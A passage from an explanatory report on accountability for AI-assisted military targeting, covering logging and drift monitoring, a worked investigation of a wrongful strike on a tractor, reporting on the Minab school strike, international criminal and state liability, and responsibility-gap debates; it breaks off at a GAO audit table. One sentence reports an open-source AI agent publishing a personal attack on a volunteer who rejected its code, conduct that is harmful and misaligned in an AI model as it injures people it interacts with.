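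## Monitoring the system and investigating harm

Under the unit's orders, a second checker has about five minutes to review each box, and three people can stop a strike. If the unit strikes a tractor anyway, investigators have to find out whether people followed the orders and whether the orders were good enough. By then the company may have replaced the model twice, and the operator is unlikely to remember how long one box was on the screen, so they will depend on what the software recorded that day.

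### What to record

Nobody can record the network's reasons, but a ministry can require a record of everything around them:

| Record | What the detector's log should hold | What it lets an inquiry check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A copy of the weights, the score threshold and all other settings | Whether the unit was using the version that officials approved |
| Input | The frame exactly as the model received it, the video before and after, and the drone's height, position and time | Whether the conditions were like those in the trials |
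| Output | Every box and score, and candidates that scored too low for a box | What the system did, including what it missed |
| Screen | What the operator saw, including warnings, and for how many seconds | Whether a person could have noticed the mistake |
| Decisions | Who accepted, checked, refused and authorised, and when | Whether people followed the orders |
| Other information | Radio intercepts, maps and intelligence reports, with their dates | What the commander relied on besides the box |

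Storing the records costs little. At five megabits per second, eight hours of drone video takes up about 18 gigabytes, and a detector with 50 million weights takes up about 200 megabytes. Preserving the records is harder, so the army should keep a copy outside the unit, where nobody involved in a strike can alter it. The contract should also let the army keep old versions of the model. Otherwise investigators may have the video frame but not the model that processed it.

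Even a complete log does not establish who is accountable for a strike. Filler distinguishes accountability from traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. Filler also points out that software can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, which people under stress rarely do. Such records help an inquiry, but they provide only part of what it has to find out.

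A log mostly lists the people who used the screen, so investigators who read only the log will probably blame the operator. For example, it might show that an operator accepted a box after 11 seconds, but not who decided how many boxes each operator had to check or who accepted training footage without tractors. Investigators also need the accountability record, which lists the officials who accepted each risk.

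### Monitoring in service

Monitoring is meant to catch problems before they kill anyone. The most common problem is drift, a change in the conditions of use that makes a system's earlier test results a poor guide to its performance. For example, farmers may bring out harvest machinery in August, or the enemy may start using netting. A ministry also has to know which systems it has, and the Ministry of Defence tells each part of British defence to identify the AI it uses, is developing or plans to use.

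Because people check every box, the number they reject gives the unit one sign of drift without extra work. On a normal day the drones film 10,000 objects and the checkers reject just under 200 boxes. If errors were independent, chance alone would rarely push rejections above 240. But real errors cluster, since one odd barn can produce a dozen wrong boxes, so the ministry should use the first few weeks of service to learn how much the number normally varies. A fall in rejections is harder to interpret, because the detector may have improved or tired checkers may be accepting everything. A separate team can find out which by re-examining a random sample of the accepted boxes.

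Missed vehicles leave no such trace. If the enemy covers its trucks, the detector draws fewer boxes, just as it would on a day with little traffic. To look for missed vehicles, the team could examine 500 unmarked objects a day, which takes nearly an hour and a half at ten seconds each. If the detector is finding 95% of military vehicles, the team will come across a missed one about every four days. If it is finding only half, they will come across two or three a day. Sampling therefore reveals a large drop in detection much sooner than a small one. The army can also drive its own trucks through the area to see whether the detector marks them, or check whether it marked vehicles that other sources found.

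Near misses, such as the tractor that scored 0.91, are valuable because they show how a mistake could happen before it does any harm. Operators will report them only if the reports do not count against them, and somebody has to read the reports from every unit together. Five boxed tractors in three weeks, all towing something long, are a reason to run a trial, but each would look like an oddity on its own.

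The British directive, JSP 936, requires staff to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds. For the duty to mean much, officials have to set the bounds beforehand, because a unit in the middle of a campaign will find reasons to keep a useful tool. The detector's might be:

- **Review within a day:** more than 240 rejected boxes, or two similar near misses in a week.
- **Suspend at once:** wrong marks on more than 3% of civilian objects, a strike on a civilian object that began with a box, a model version that nobody approved, or a failure of the recording software.

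Instead of scrapping a suspended detector, the army could return to an earlier version or limit the detector to conditions where it still works. A retrained version would need new trials before use. These options are much easier if the ministry planned for them when it bought the detector. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank policy memo, recommends purchasing standards for both the reliability of such systems and how easily people can monitor them.

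### Investigating a wrong strike

One September afternoon, the unit strikes a tractor towing an irrigation boom, a long arm of metal pipe, and kills the driver. According to the log, the detector gave the tractor a score of 0.88, and the software draws a box around anything that scores 0.50 or above. The operator accepted the box after 11 seconds. The second checker reviewed the footage for 50 seconds with the box visible, although the orders called for a check without it. The commander also had a radio intercept that placed an enemy gun somewhere in the district.

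The investigators first run the stored frame through the stored version of the model. The score is again 0.88, so they have the right version, frame and settings. A tiny difference would have been acceptable, because processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A score of 0.60 would have meant that something was missing from the record.

They then change one feature of the frame at a time:

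| Change to the frame | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Trees hidden | 0.86 |
| Tractor's shadow removed | 0.83 |
| Boom hidden | 0.22 |

The boom clearly matters. But the drone had also filmed the tractor and boom nine minutes earlier, and the model gives that frame only 0.34. The drone was at 2,800 metres in the earlier frame and had climbed to 3,400 by the later one to avoid ground fire. The light and the angle had also changed, so the two frames cannot prove that height made the difference.

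The old test cases do not help much. They include 40 tractors with long loads, of which the detector marked three, but the testers filmed all of them from below 3,000 metres. The investigators therefore run a new trial with different tractors in different fields:

| | Filmed from 2,500 metres | Filmed from 3,400 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor alone | 4 of 200 marked | 10 of 200 marked |
| Tractor with boom | 14 of 200 marked | 124 of 200 marked |

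Neither the boom nor the height causes many errors alone, but together they produce a wrong mark 62% of the time. The operational design domain ended at 3,000 metres, so the drone was outside it. The test report gave that limit. Whoever wrote the unit's orders included the area, season and hours but left out the height. The software had access to the drone's height but displayed no warning. Another unit had reported a boxed tractor and boom 11 days earlier, in a system the detector's accountable officer did not read.

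Investigators can also test the human part. They mix the footage with other clips and show it to 40 operators from other units. Of the 20 who see the box and have 50 seconds to decide, 13 call the tractor a military vehicle, compared with four of the 20 who have five minutes and no box. The second checker's mistake was therefore common in those conditions, and the check in the orders would probably have prevented it. The result does not show whether the extra time or the missing box helped more, and operators in a quiet room may do better than a team under fire.

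The inquiry now has a cause it can act on, but nobody knows why the network scores a boom filmed from high up as a military vehicle.

The new trial made up for the artificial look of the edited frames, but replay has other weaknesses. Changing one feature at a time can mislead. If the trees and the boom had each been enough to produce a high score, hiding either one would have changed little, and the investigators might have wrongly ruled out both. They should therefore hide features in pairs too. A language model may give a different answer each time it receives the same input, so investigators may need to run it hundreds of times and report how often each answer appears. If a system has kept learning since the strike and nobody saved a copy, investigators cannot replay the version that was used.

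A replay also cannot establish whether the strike would have happened without the box, because the commander had the intercept and might have ordered a strike after seeing the tractor on ordinary video. The investigators have to ask the commander and check the answer against messages sent at the time. A forum then has to judge whether it was reasonable to rely on the box, since rerunning the model cannot settle that.

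### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and some estimates reach 175 or more. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the compound, while Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that two hit the school and its grounds.

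There is strong evidence that the strike was American. Amnesty International USA concluded from video, photographs of missile fragments, satellite images and three interviews that a Tomahawk missile hit the school. A US military inquiry preliminarily found that American forces were responsible, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have Tomahawks, but The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* notes that no American official had offered evidence for this. In September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

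Public sources also show that the building, once part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had been separate from it for years. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016, and found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had its own website. An analyst could probably have identified the building as a school from online sources.

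Independent investigators could not establish why the Americans struck the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs and called for an inquiry into whether those responsible should have known that the building was a school full of children. Amnesty International UK could not speak directly to witnesses or families because Iran had shut down the internet. In any case, the information that would explain the strike is mainly in American records.

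What the public has heard about those records comes from anonymous sources, and remains an allegation until the Pentagon publishes its findings:

- **A lost correction:** In June, Bloomberg's sources said that an American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site was a school, but had recorded this in a tool with no link to the official targeting database. The fullest version available is E. Pluribus Unum (2026), in *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*, a forum copy of an article by the Russian state outlet RT, so the details need caution.
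- **Ignored warnings:** In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned people to recheck old intelligence, and that they had ignored the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays the account.
- **Several failures together:** In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

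The first two accounts are compatible, since software can warn that a record is old without knowing what has changed at the site. But they have different consequences for accountability. If the correction never reached the people who chose the target, the fault lies largely with whoever left the databases unconnected, but if those people dismissed a warning, they are accountable for that decision.

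AI's role is less clear. Investigators were already examining it in March, including the part played by Maven, according to Samaa TV. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), which summarizes the September report in Russian, names Maven among the things the Pentagon used. Erfan writes in the headline that the Pentagon blamed AI, but in the article describes AI as only one of several causes. The public accounts do not establish that a model chose the school or misidentified the building.

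Most likely, AI helped people process a bad record faster than they checked it. If so, opacity was probably not the main problem. Even a perfect explanation of Maven's output would have traced it to an outdated entry for a naval base. The date of that entry would have been more useful to a commander than any information about the model's weights.

The inquiry's findings remain secret. It opened in March, and investigators then interviewed service members (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the document had been almost finished for months and that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on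 3 November (cited in Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). It seems not to have been released by early December. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, therefore had to use the available evidence to examine whether the strike broke international humanitarian law.

Congress held a hearing on military AI and human rights in Washington on 16 September. The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none from the Pentagon. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said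 human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. CNN's account of Minab, if correct, would support them, but their testimony is expert opinion about such systems and does not establish what happened there.

The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compares new satellite images with old records could well have identified the school. But if CNN's sources are right, the targeting platform was already producing warnings, and more warnings will help only if people have time to investigate them. The log should record who dismissed each warning and why.

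## Assigning blame and liability after harm

The inquiry into the September strike established how the tractor driver died. It did not decide who was to blame, in the sense of having acted badly despite a fair chance to do better. Nor did it decide whom a court could punish or who should compensate the driver's family. International law addresses these questions through its rules on individual crimes, command responsibility and state responsibility, and the detector's opacity is a much bigger obstacle under some of these rules than under others.

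### Crimes by individuals

The International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* (1998), the main treaty on war crimes, makes it a crime to direct an attack against civilians. But under Article 30, the court can punish people only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The operator, the second checker and the commander all believed that the tractor was a military vehicle, so none of them committed this crime.

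Recklessness is easier to prove than intent. Reckless people knowingly take a substantial risk, while negligent people fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (in Gless and Whalen-Bridge, eds., 2024), the lawyer Marta Bo discusses both standards and writes that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal accepted recklessness for indiscriminate attacks. According to the Case Matrix Network, a resource for war crimes lawyers, the tribunal's trial judges did not accept even gross negligence for killings, and Article 30 of the Rome Statute includes neither recklessness nor negligence.

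Judges at the International Criminal Court have been inconsistent on whether Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers *dolus eventualis*, a concept close to recklessness. *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009) compares two early rulings. In January 2007, pre-trial judges in the Lubanga case held that Article 30 does cover it. In September 2008, pre-trial judges in the Katanga case avoided relying on the concept. Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 30 includes it.

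Whether a court accepts recklessness or requires knowledge could decide a case about the vehicle detector. Suppose a commander knows that only 32% of the detector's boxes in the area are right, and orders ten strikes based only on those boxes. The commander knows that each strike will probably hit the wrong thing, but not that it will. The chance that all ten strikes are right is about one in 89,000, so the commander can be practically certain that at least one will go wrong. A court that accepts recklessness might convict over a single strike. Article 30 does not settle whether near-certainty about a series of strikes counts as knowledge about the one that killed somebody.

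Opacity is a poor defence against a charge of recklessness, because recklessness depends on the risk the commander knew about. A commander who has read that two boxes in three are wrong gains nothing by pleading that nobody knows why. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo expects war crimes law on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) to shift towards what people knew about risks and whether they failed to supervise. Causation may be a harder problem, because tests of causation often depend on what a person could foresee, and Bo warns that a black box may make such a test impossible to apply. As of 2025, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over AI-enabled targeting, so nobody knew how courts would respond.

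When an autonomous weapon attacks, a prosecutor might not be able to show that a person carried out the attack. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines whether the weapon's "actions" could count as an act in law. The question is simple for the vehicle detector, because one person ordered the strike and another fired. If the army built the detector into a missile that chose its own targets, the prosecutor might instead charge somebody with failing to stop the attack. Bo has explored this possibility in work summarised in the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*.

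Armed forces tend to describe such deaths as mistakes. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon called it a "tragic mistake". *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) argues that some mistakes are criminal and that states have a duty to prevent some of them. The paper also describes how blame can disappear within a targeting team. The analyst who estimates civilian casualties feels pressure from the commander, the commander trusts the analyst's information, and each concludes that the fault lies elsewhere. If the team uses a detector whose outputs cannot be explained, both can blame the detector too.

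### Commanders

Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. The commander must have known, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, so Article 28 looks like a promising way to hold liable a commander who ignored warnings about the detector.

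A machine's error cannot trigger command responsibility. Article 28 makes commanders liable for crimes that their subordinates commit, and software cannot form the intent that a crime requires. Bo cites an article on this point by the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro, "A Weapon is No Subordinate". If a detector misleads an operator into honestly believing that a tractor is a gun carrier, the operator has not committed a crime either. Even a very careless commander would then not be liable under Article 28, because no subordinate committed a crime.

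Article 28 could apply if an operator used the detector to hide a crime. Suppose an operator recognises a tractor, wants the driver dead, and reports a military vehicle, citing the score of 0.88. A commander who had heard of operators doing this and did nothing could be guilty along with the operator. Opacity would make the case harder to prove, because the operator could blame a score that nobody can explain. The prosecutor would have to show from the video and the screen records what the operator must have seen.

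In a University of Oxford (2023) lecture, Spadaro mentions a criticism unrelated to AI, that command responsibility holds superiors responsible for the war crimes themselves when they only failed to act. Extending the rule to software errors would make this mismatch worse, since the commander would be responsible for a crime that nobody had committed.

### Developers

A company's engineers work far from any strike, and prosecutors tend to charge the person nearest the harm. Bo's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Federal safety investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver, but prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the investigation of the company.

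Bo argues that developers can in principle be criminally responsible if the harm came from a risk they could understand and foresee and that it was their job to prevent. An engineer who badly designs the part of a program that identifies targets might meet this test. An engineer probably would not meet it if another firm had mislabelled the footage, or if the enemy had jammed the sensors in a way nobody expected.

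Engineers who cannot predict a particular error by an opaque system can still foresee the kinds of error that turned up in their tests. Unfortunately, if a company can be blamed for errors it could foresee, it has a reason not to look for them.

The engineer's state of mind is another obstacle to prosecution. In many countries, an engineer who carelessly programs a car that kills a pedestrian could be guilty of negligent homicide. Bo points out that negligence in programming a weapon cannot amount to a war crime, and that even recklessness may not be enough at the International Criminal Court.

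### The state

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires that the conduct be attributable to the state and that it breach one of the state's international obligations. Attribution is easy to establish, without anyone having to explain an AI system's output, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they disobey orders.

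It can be much less clear whether there was a breach. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines an army base whose defensive gun can recognise approaching people as well as missiles. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach the base carrying machetes and ignore its warnings, and the system marks them as a threat. The commander asks human sentries to check, and they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that the state broke no rule by firing if no further check was feasible, because the commander made an honest and reasonable mistake.

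Support for this view is modest. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission declined to hold Eritrea responsible for some shelling damage because there was no evidence that it had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the ban on attacking civilians as covering only intentional attacks. Other lawyers think an attack on civilians breaks the rule even if it was an honest mistake.

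Pacholska then supposes that the gun fires without human approval. In this case the state is responsible, because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target, and the wrongful act is the commander's decision to use such a weapon. That could be unfair to a commander who used a properly reviewed weapon in conditions like those it was tested in. Pacholska therefore suggests treating a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state, so that its conduct would count as the state's own, though no state or court has tried this.

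Opacity affects whether a mistake was reasonable, but not whether the conduct was the state's. The state would need evidence that its soldiers had good grounds to rely on the detector, such as trials in similar conditions and human checks. In the September case it has no such trials, because the drone was above 3,000 metres, and no reliable human check, because the second checker saw the detector's box. The state is therefore probably responsible for the driver's death.

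A government might instead blame a malfunction. International law usually excuses a simple mechanical failure as an event beyond the state's control, but Pacholska cautions against treating every AI failure as a technical error. The excuse would be weak here because the detector did not break down, and the investigators got the same score when they ran the same frame through the same weights.

### Compensation without fault

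Even if the state is responsible, the driver's family may receive nothing. Claims under the law of state responsibility belong to the victim's government, which may decline to bring them or waive them in a peace treaty. Individuals can rarely sue for themselves. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that states' near-blanket immunity from such suits rests on policy choices that do not justify it.

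In *The Case for War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes a permanent international institution through which states would compensate civilians harmed in armed conflict, whether or not the harm was unlawful. A tort is a wrong for which a court can order compensation even if no one committed a crime. Crootof deliberately leaves the design open. Claims could go to a court-like tribunal, something more like an insurance fund, or a mixture of the two that lets families choose between a quick payment and a fuller hearing. In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), Crootof describes further choices, including what harm should qualify and what defences a state could raise.

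Under no-fault liability, the system's opacity would hardly matter. The driver's family would have to show that the strike killed him and which state carried it out, but not why the detector marked his tractor. The ministry would also have a financial reason to prevent more deaths, and the claims would reveal patterns that separate inquiries miss.

The main weakness is political, because the states that drop the most bombs would have to pay the most and so would have the least reason to join. A rich state might also come to treat the payments as a running cost. Crootof answers that war torts would exist alongside criminal trials and state responsibility, as ordinary torts exist alongside ordinary crimes. Still, the driver's family would not learn from a payment who had decided to use the detector above farmland.

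### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that no legal reform could solve the deeper problem. Andreas Matthias gave the responsibility gap its name in a 2004 article on machines that learn. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee its behaviour.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that no person wrote and that may change during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can foresee what it will do.
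3. For some of the harm such machines cause, therefore, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He started from the premise that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. ITSS Verona, a security studies association, summarises his reasoning about the makers and the soldier who launched the weapon. The makers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might hit the wrong target, or if it can act beyond its original programming. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Blaming the soldier would also be unfair, because the weapon chose the target independently. Sparrow also thinks nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. He concludes that if nobody can be held responsible, using the weapon is wrong.

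Matthias's claim about foresight is too strong for the vehicle detector. The company froze the detector's weights before the trials, and the testers know that it marks about 2% of civilian objects. They cannot foresee which tractor it will mark next, but a car maker that fits brakes with a known failure rate cannot foresee which car will crash either, and people rightly hold it responsible for accepting that rate. The claim fits a system that keeps learning in the field better, because even the error rate may change before anyone measures it.

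Sparrow's argument applies only indirectly to the detector, because people make the final decision. But a person who has 20 seconds to approve a target may have little more control than someone who launches an autonomous weapon. Bo thinks the two kinds of system raise similar difficulties for this reason.

### Ways to fill the gap

One reply is to blame people for the earlier decision to use the weapon. ITSS Verona argues, against Sparrow, that people who deploy an autonomous weapon should know that it may hit the wrong target. They cannot control its choice, but they can leave it switched off. This argument works well when the decision was bad, but it is less convincing if the commander had no real alternative or if a careful decision happened to end badly.

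Institutions can also be responsible. A ministry can investigate, change its rules, apologise and pay, even if none of its staff knew enough to prevent the death. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, accepts that a gap may never close entirely and proposes largely institutional remedies, such as clear rules about who validates, approves and monitors a system. But a ministry cannot go to prison, and taxpayers fund its fines. If its staff never face consequences, they may have little reason to take more care.

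Officials can also take on responsibility in advance by signing the accountability record and agreeing to answer for what follows, including errors nobody could have predicted, as a ship's captain does. This gives the family and parliament a named person to question, but it does not make that person guilty. Jailing an official who took every reasonable precaution would still be unjust, even if the official had agreed to it beforehand. A junior officer's agreement also means little if the officer could not refuse the post.

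The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that some gaps in accountability are tolerable. As Bo describes the argument, a human soldier who attacks a car genuinely believing it is an enemy tank already goes unpunished, so AI creates a new problem only if it makes such cases more common. Heller expects AI to make them rarer, because machines do not panic or lose their tempers.

Bo answers that today's gap is not inevitable and that human and machine errors are hard to compare. Nobody has good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target. The two kinds of error also cause one another, as when an engineer mislabels footage and an operator then trusts the resulting box. Better accuracy might not shrink the gap if AI also lets the army make many more strikes.

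Heller is right that a death for which nobody deserves punishment is not in itself an injustice in the legal system. But accepting that nobody will be punished can easily mean that there is no inquiry, apology or payment either.

### Whether accountability is sometimes impossible

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of the gap, which it calls constitutive AI unaccountability. It arises when people, systems and institutions are arranged so that nobody who can answer for an outcome is available, and no effort can create accountability unless the arrangement changes.

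The researchers drew on 15 papers and on 27 interviews they had conducted with AI professionals for a broader project on accountability. Thirteen of the interviewees worked on technical aspects of AI, seven on legal aspects and seven on social aspects. One researcher sorted the passages by theme, and the others reviewed the results. They identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability, grouped them into nine categories, and found eight ways in which one category makes another worse. For example, a long supply chain makes a system harder to understand and lets each company blame others. Two of the conditions appeared only in the interviews, including that people who build or run AI systems often do not know that standards for their work exist.

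The researchers then turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. An OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who rejected its code, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw. They acknowledge that the number may be high partly because they chose an unusually autonomous system. They also used only three public sources.

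The paper's results are less bleak than its title suggests. It places the conditions on a scale, and accountability is impossible under any arrangement only at the far end, because an AI system cannot feel remorse or serve a sentence. New rules or different incentives would change most of the other conditions, though people who benefit from the present arrangements may resist. The impossible cases matter less in defence because few people there propose to put the software on trial.

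The study covers civilian AI, but some of its questions also apply to the vehicle detector: whether anyone can explain a particular output, whether investigators can trace the harm to particular decisions, and whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. No one can explain the detector's output, but investigators can trace the harm if the army kept the video frame, the model and the accountability record. The responsible person's authority depends on how the ministry set up the post. An army can therefore remain accountable for a system it cannot explain, but it could lose that accountability if it keeps poor records or gives the responsible officials no power to intervene.

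Elke Schwarz is less interested in closing the gap with better procedures. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, Schwarz complains that work on "responsible AI" centres on legal compliance, although lawful conduct is not necessarily ethical. Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. On this view, being responsible means answering to the people an action affects and treating them as human beings, not data points. An army that satisfied every reviewer but never spoke to the driver's family would therefore have failed in its responsibility.

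This is a useful correction to a debate that mostly concerns soldiers, officials and companies, but it helps less in deciding which officer should lose a command. Schwarz also wants people to ask whether their present choices are leading to a more violent future, which no inquiry into a single strike can answer.

### Four versions of the strike

The theories are easier to judge against cases. In each case below, the detector marks a tractor towing a boom, the army strikes it, and the driver dies, but the cause is different. The liability entries give the likely position under current law.

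| What went wrong | Who is blameworthy | Who is liable | Who must still answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier hid a failed test | The manager who hid it, and anyone who helped | The company, to the ministry. The manager perhaps, under national criminal law | The ministry's testers and the official who approved the detector |
| The ministry fielded the system outside its tested conditions | The official who approved the use without a good reason | The state, probably | The minister, and the commander if the limits were known |
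| The commander ignored a limit | The commander | The state, and the commander through military discipline. A war crime is possible only if recklessness is enough | The commander's superiors, and whoever decided how many checkers the unit had |
| Everyone complied and a rare error occurred | Nobody, if the accepted error rate was defensible | Probably nobody | The officials who accepted the error rate, and the state |

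Suppose the company ran a trial in which the detector wrongly marked 29 of 50 tractors with booms, and a manager left the results out of the file for the ministry. We can blame the manager without being able to explain the network. Under Bo's test, the manager is at fault because the risk was foreseeable and reporting it was part of the job. A war crimes charge would probably still fail, because the manager could have expected soldiers to catch the detector's mistakes. The ministry could claim against the company for breach of contract. The driver's family would struggle to sue the supplier, at least in American courts.

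The ministry cannot put all the blame on the company's dishonesty. If the detector marks 58% of tractors that have booms, testing it on five of them would have revealed the problem about 99% of the time. The testers have to explain why they did not run this test on farmland, where such tractors are common.

Now suppose that the company disclosed everything, but a ministry official sent the detector to a snow-covered region that no trial had covered. The official knew about this limit, and so can be blamed even though nobody can explain how the detector behaves in snow. The official would be less blameworthy if the unit was under fire and had no other way to find the enemy guns. The state would probably be responsible, because using a detector untested in snow to choose targets near farms is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets. Article 28 would not apply to the official, because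 no subordinate committed a crime. If nobody had told the operators about the limit, blaming them would put them in a moral crumple zone.

In the third version, the commander sees trucks escaping, cancels the second check and orders a strike after looking at the box for ten seconds. The commander knew that two boxes in three were wrong and chose to skip the check meant to catch them. That is a strong case for discipline, and for a criminal charge in any court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt. The state is also responsible, even though the commander broke its orders. The checks took about 12 hours of work a day. If the commander's superiors sent too few people to do them, they helped create the pressure to skip checks and should have to explain why they sent so few.

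The fourth version comes closest to a true responsibility gap. The drone flew within the tested conditions, the second checker worked without seeing the box, and both people honestly believed the boom was a gun barrel. On the earlier figures, about two wrong boxes a day reach the commander along with 95 right ones. If the commander rejects nine in ten of the wrong ones and orders strikes on all the rest, about one strike in 480 will hit a wrong target. The officials could have calculated that a campaign of 1,000 strikes would hit about two wrong targets, although they could not have known that this driver would die.

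The officials deserve blame only if that rate was indefensible, given what the strikes achieved and the harm other methods would have done. If it was defensible, nobody deserves punishment, and Heller's view seems right. Filler argues that leaders in war face choices in which every option does harm and leaves some moral burden. This fits the officials, who may have acted reasonably and still owe the family an honest account. They could explain that the boom raised the score, that nobody knows why, and that they had accepted a small risk of such a death. The family should also receive compensation, which Crootof's proposal could guarantee and current law does not.

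A ministry could abuse this version by setting limits so loose that everyone always complies, or by leaving out a limit, such as one on height, entirely. A forum that is told everyone followed the rules should therefore examine who wrote them and what evidence they had.

The actual September strike combines several of these failures. Whoever wrote the unit's orders left out a limit that was in the test report, the second checker ignored the instruction to work without the box, and the accountable officer did not check a system that held a relevant warning. All three deserve some blame, though the officer deserves less if nobody had provided access to the reports. None of them appears to have committed a war crime. Bo's warning about linked errors applies here, because any of the three, if tried alone, could plausibly argue that the death was mostly someone else's fault.

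## Overseeing defence AI from outside the ministry

The three people who share the blame for the September strike work for the same ministry as the investigators who worked out what each of them did. Even if a ministry investigates itself honestly, the driver's family, parliament and other governments have to trust its findings, because secrecy will usually prevent them from examining the operation themselves. Access to the model would not help much, because nobody can read the reasons for a strike from its weights.

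Outside overseers can still examine what officials did when nobody can explain the model. In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an intruder could get in. A military's accountability surface can similarly be understood as the set of points where an outsider can ask a question and check the answer. Its size has little to do with how opaque the models are. An army that fields a detector nobody can explain, but lets auditors see every trial, signature and complaint, has a larger accountability surface than one that uses only readable lists of rules and refuses all questions about them.

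### What outsiders can check

For the vehicle detector, an auditor with no access to the weights or the strike footage could still learn a good deal:

| Item | What the auditor could find out | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Whether the ministry knows which units use the detector | An official may have listed it as mapping software, or not at all |
| Test results | Whether the 299 ambulances were different vehicles or one vehicle filmed 299 times | Good results say nothing about conditions outside the trials |
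| Named owners | Whether the accountable officer still holds the post and can suspend the detector | A name on a form does not prove that the person understood the risk |
| Staffing | Whether the unit has enough people for 12 hours of checking a day | Filled posts do not guarantee skill |
| Waivers | How many systems skipped a review, why, and until when | A low number may mean that the exemptions are so wide that nobody needs a waiver |
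| Incident counts | Whether wrong boxes are becoming more common per 10,000 objects | A fall may mean that operators have stopped reporting |

These items are more useful together. For example, cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office raised the number of programmes per civilian post from about two to nearly six. An outsider can calculate this ratio without seeing any test reports, though it is crude because the office also has military staff and some programmes need far more attention than others.

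An inventory of AI uses is an obvious place for outside oversight to start. US civilian agencies have to submit one, but the Department of Defense is exempt, as the congressional auditors at GAO noted in a review of generative AI. An earlier GAO review found that the department's own inventory left out classified activities, so it may omit the systems that outsiders most need to know about.

### The October 2026 audit

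On 14 October 2026 GAO published a study of how the Defense Department oversees what it calls Responsible AI. The deputy secretary of defense set six tenets for Responsible AI in 2021, on matters such as governance and testing. In 2022 the department listed 64 lines of effort to carry them out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo and not from a departmental instruction.

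The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including all five armed services under it, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI system. The systems included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025, with information on the cases updated to March 2026. The main answers were:

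| Question about the selected system | Answers |
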